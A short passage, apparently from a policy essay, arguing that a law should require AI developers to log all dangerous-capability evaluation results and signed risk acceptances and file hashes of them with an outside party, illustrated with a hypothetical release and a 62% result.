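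Supporters of record-keeping can answer that Boeing's experience supports having fewer requirements and letting software do most of the recording. A law could require developers to keep every dangerous-capability result, including those from abandoned runs, and every signed risk acceptance, and to file a hash of each with an outside party the same day. For the hypothetical release, that would have meant two automatic log entries and one page from the executive. An inspector could check most of this against the job scheduler's records without having to judge anyone's written reasoning. No retention rule would stop the executive from giving empty reasons on that page, but the 62% result would be on record, and someone could ask him about it.
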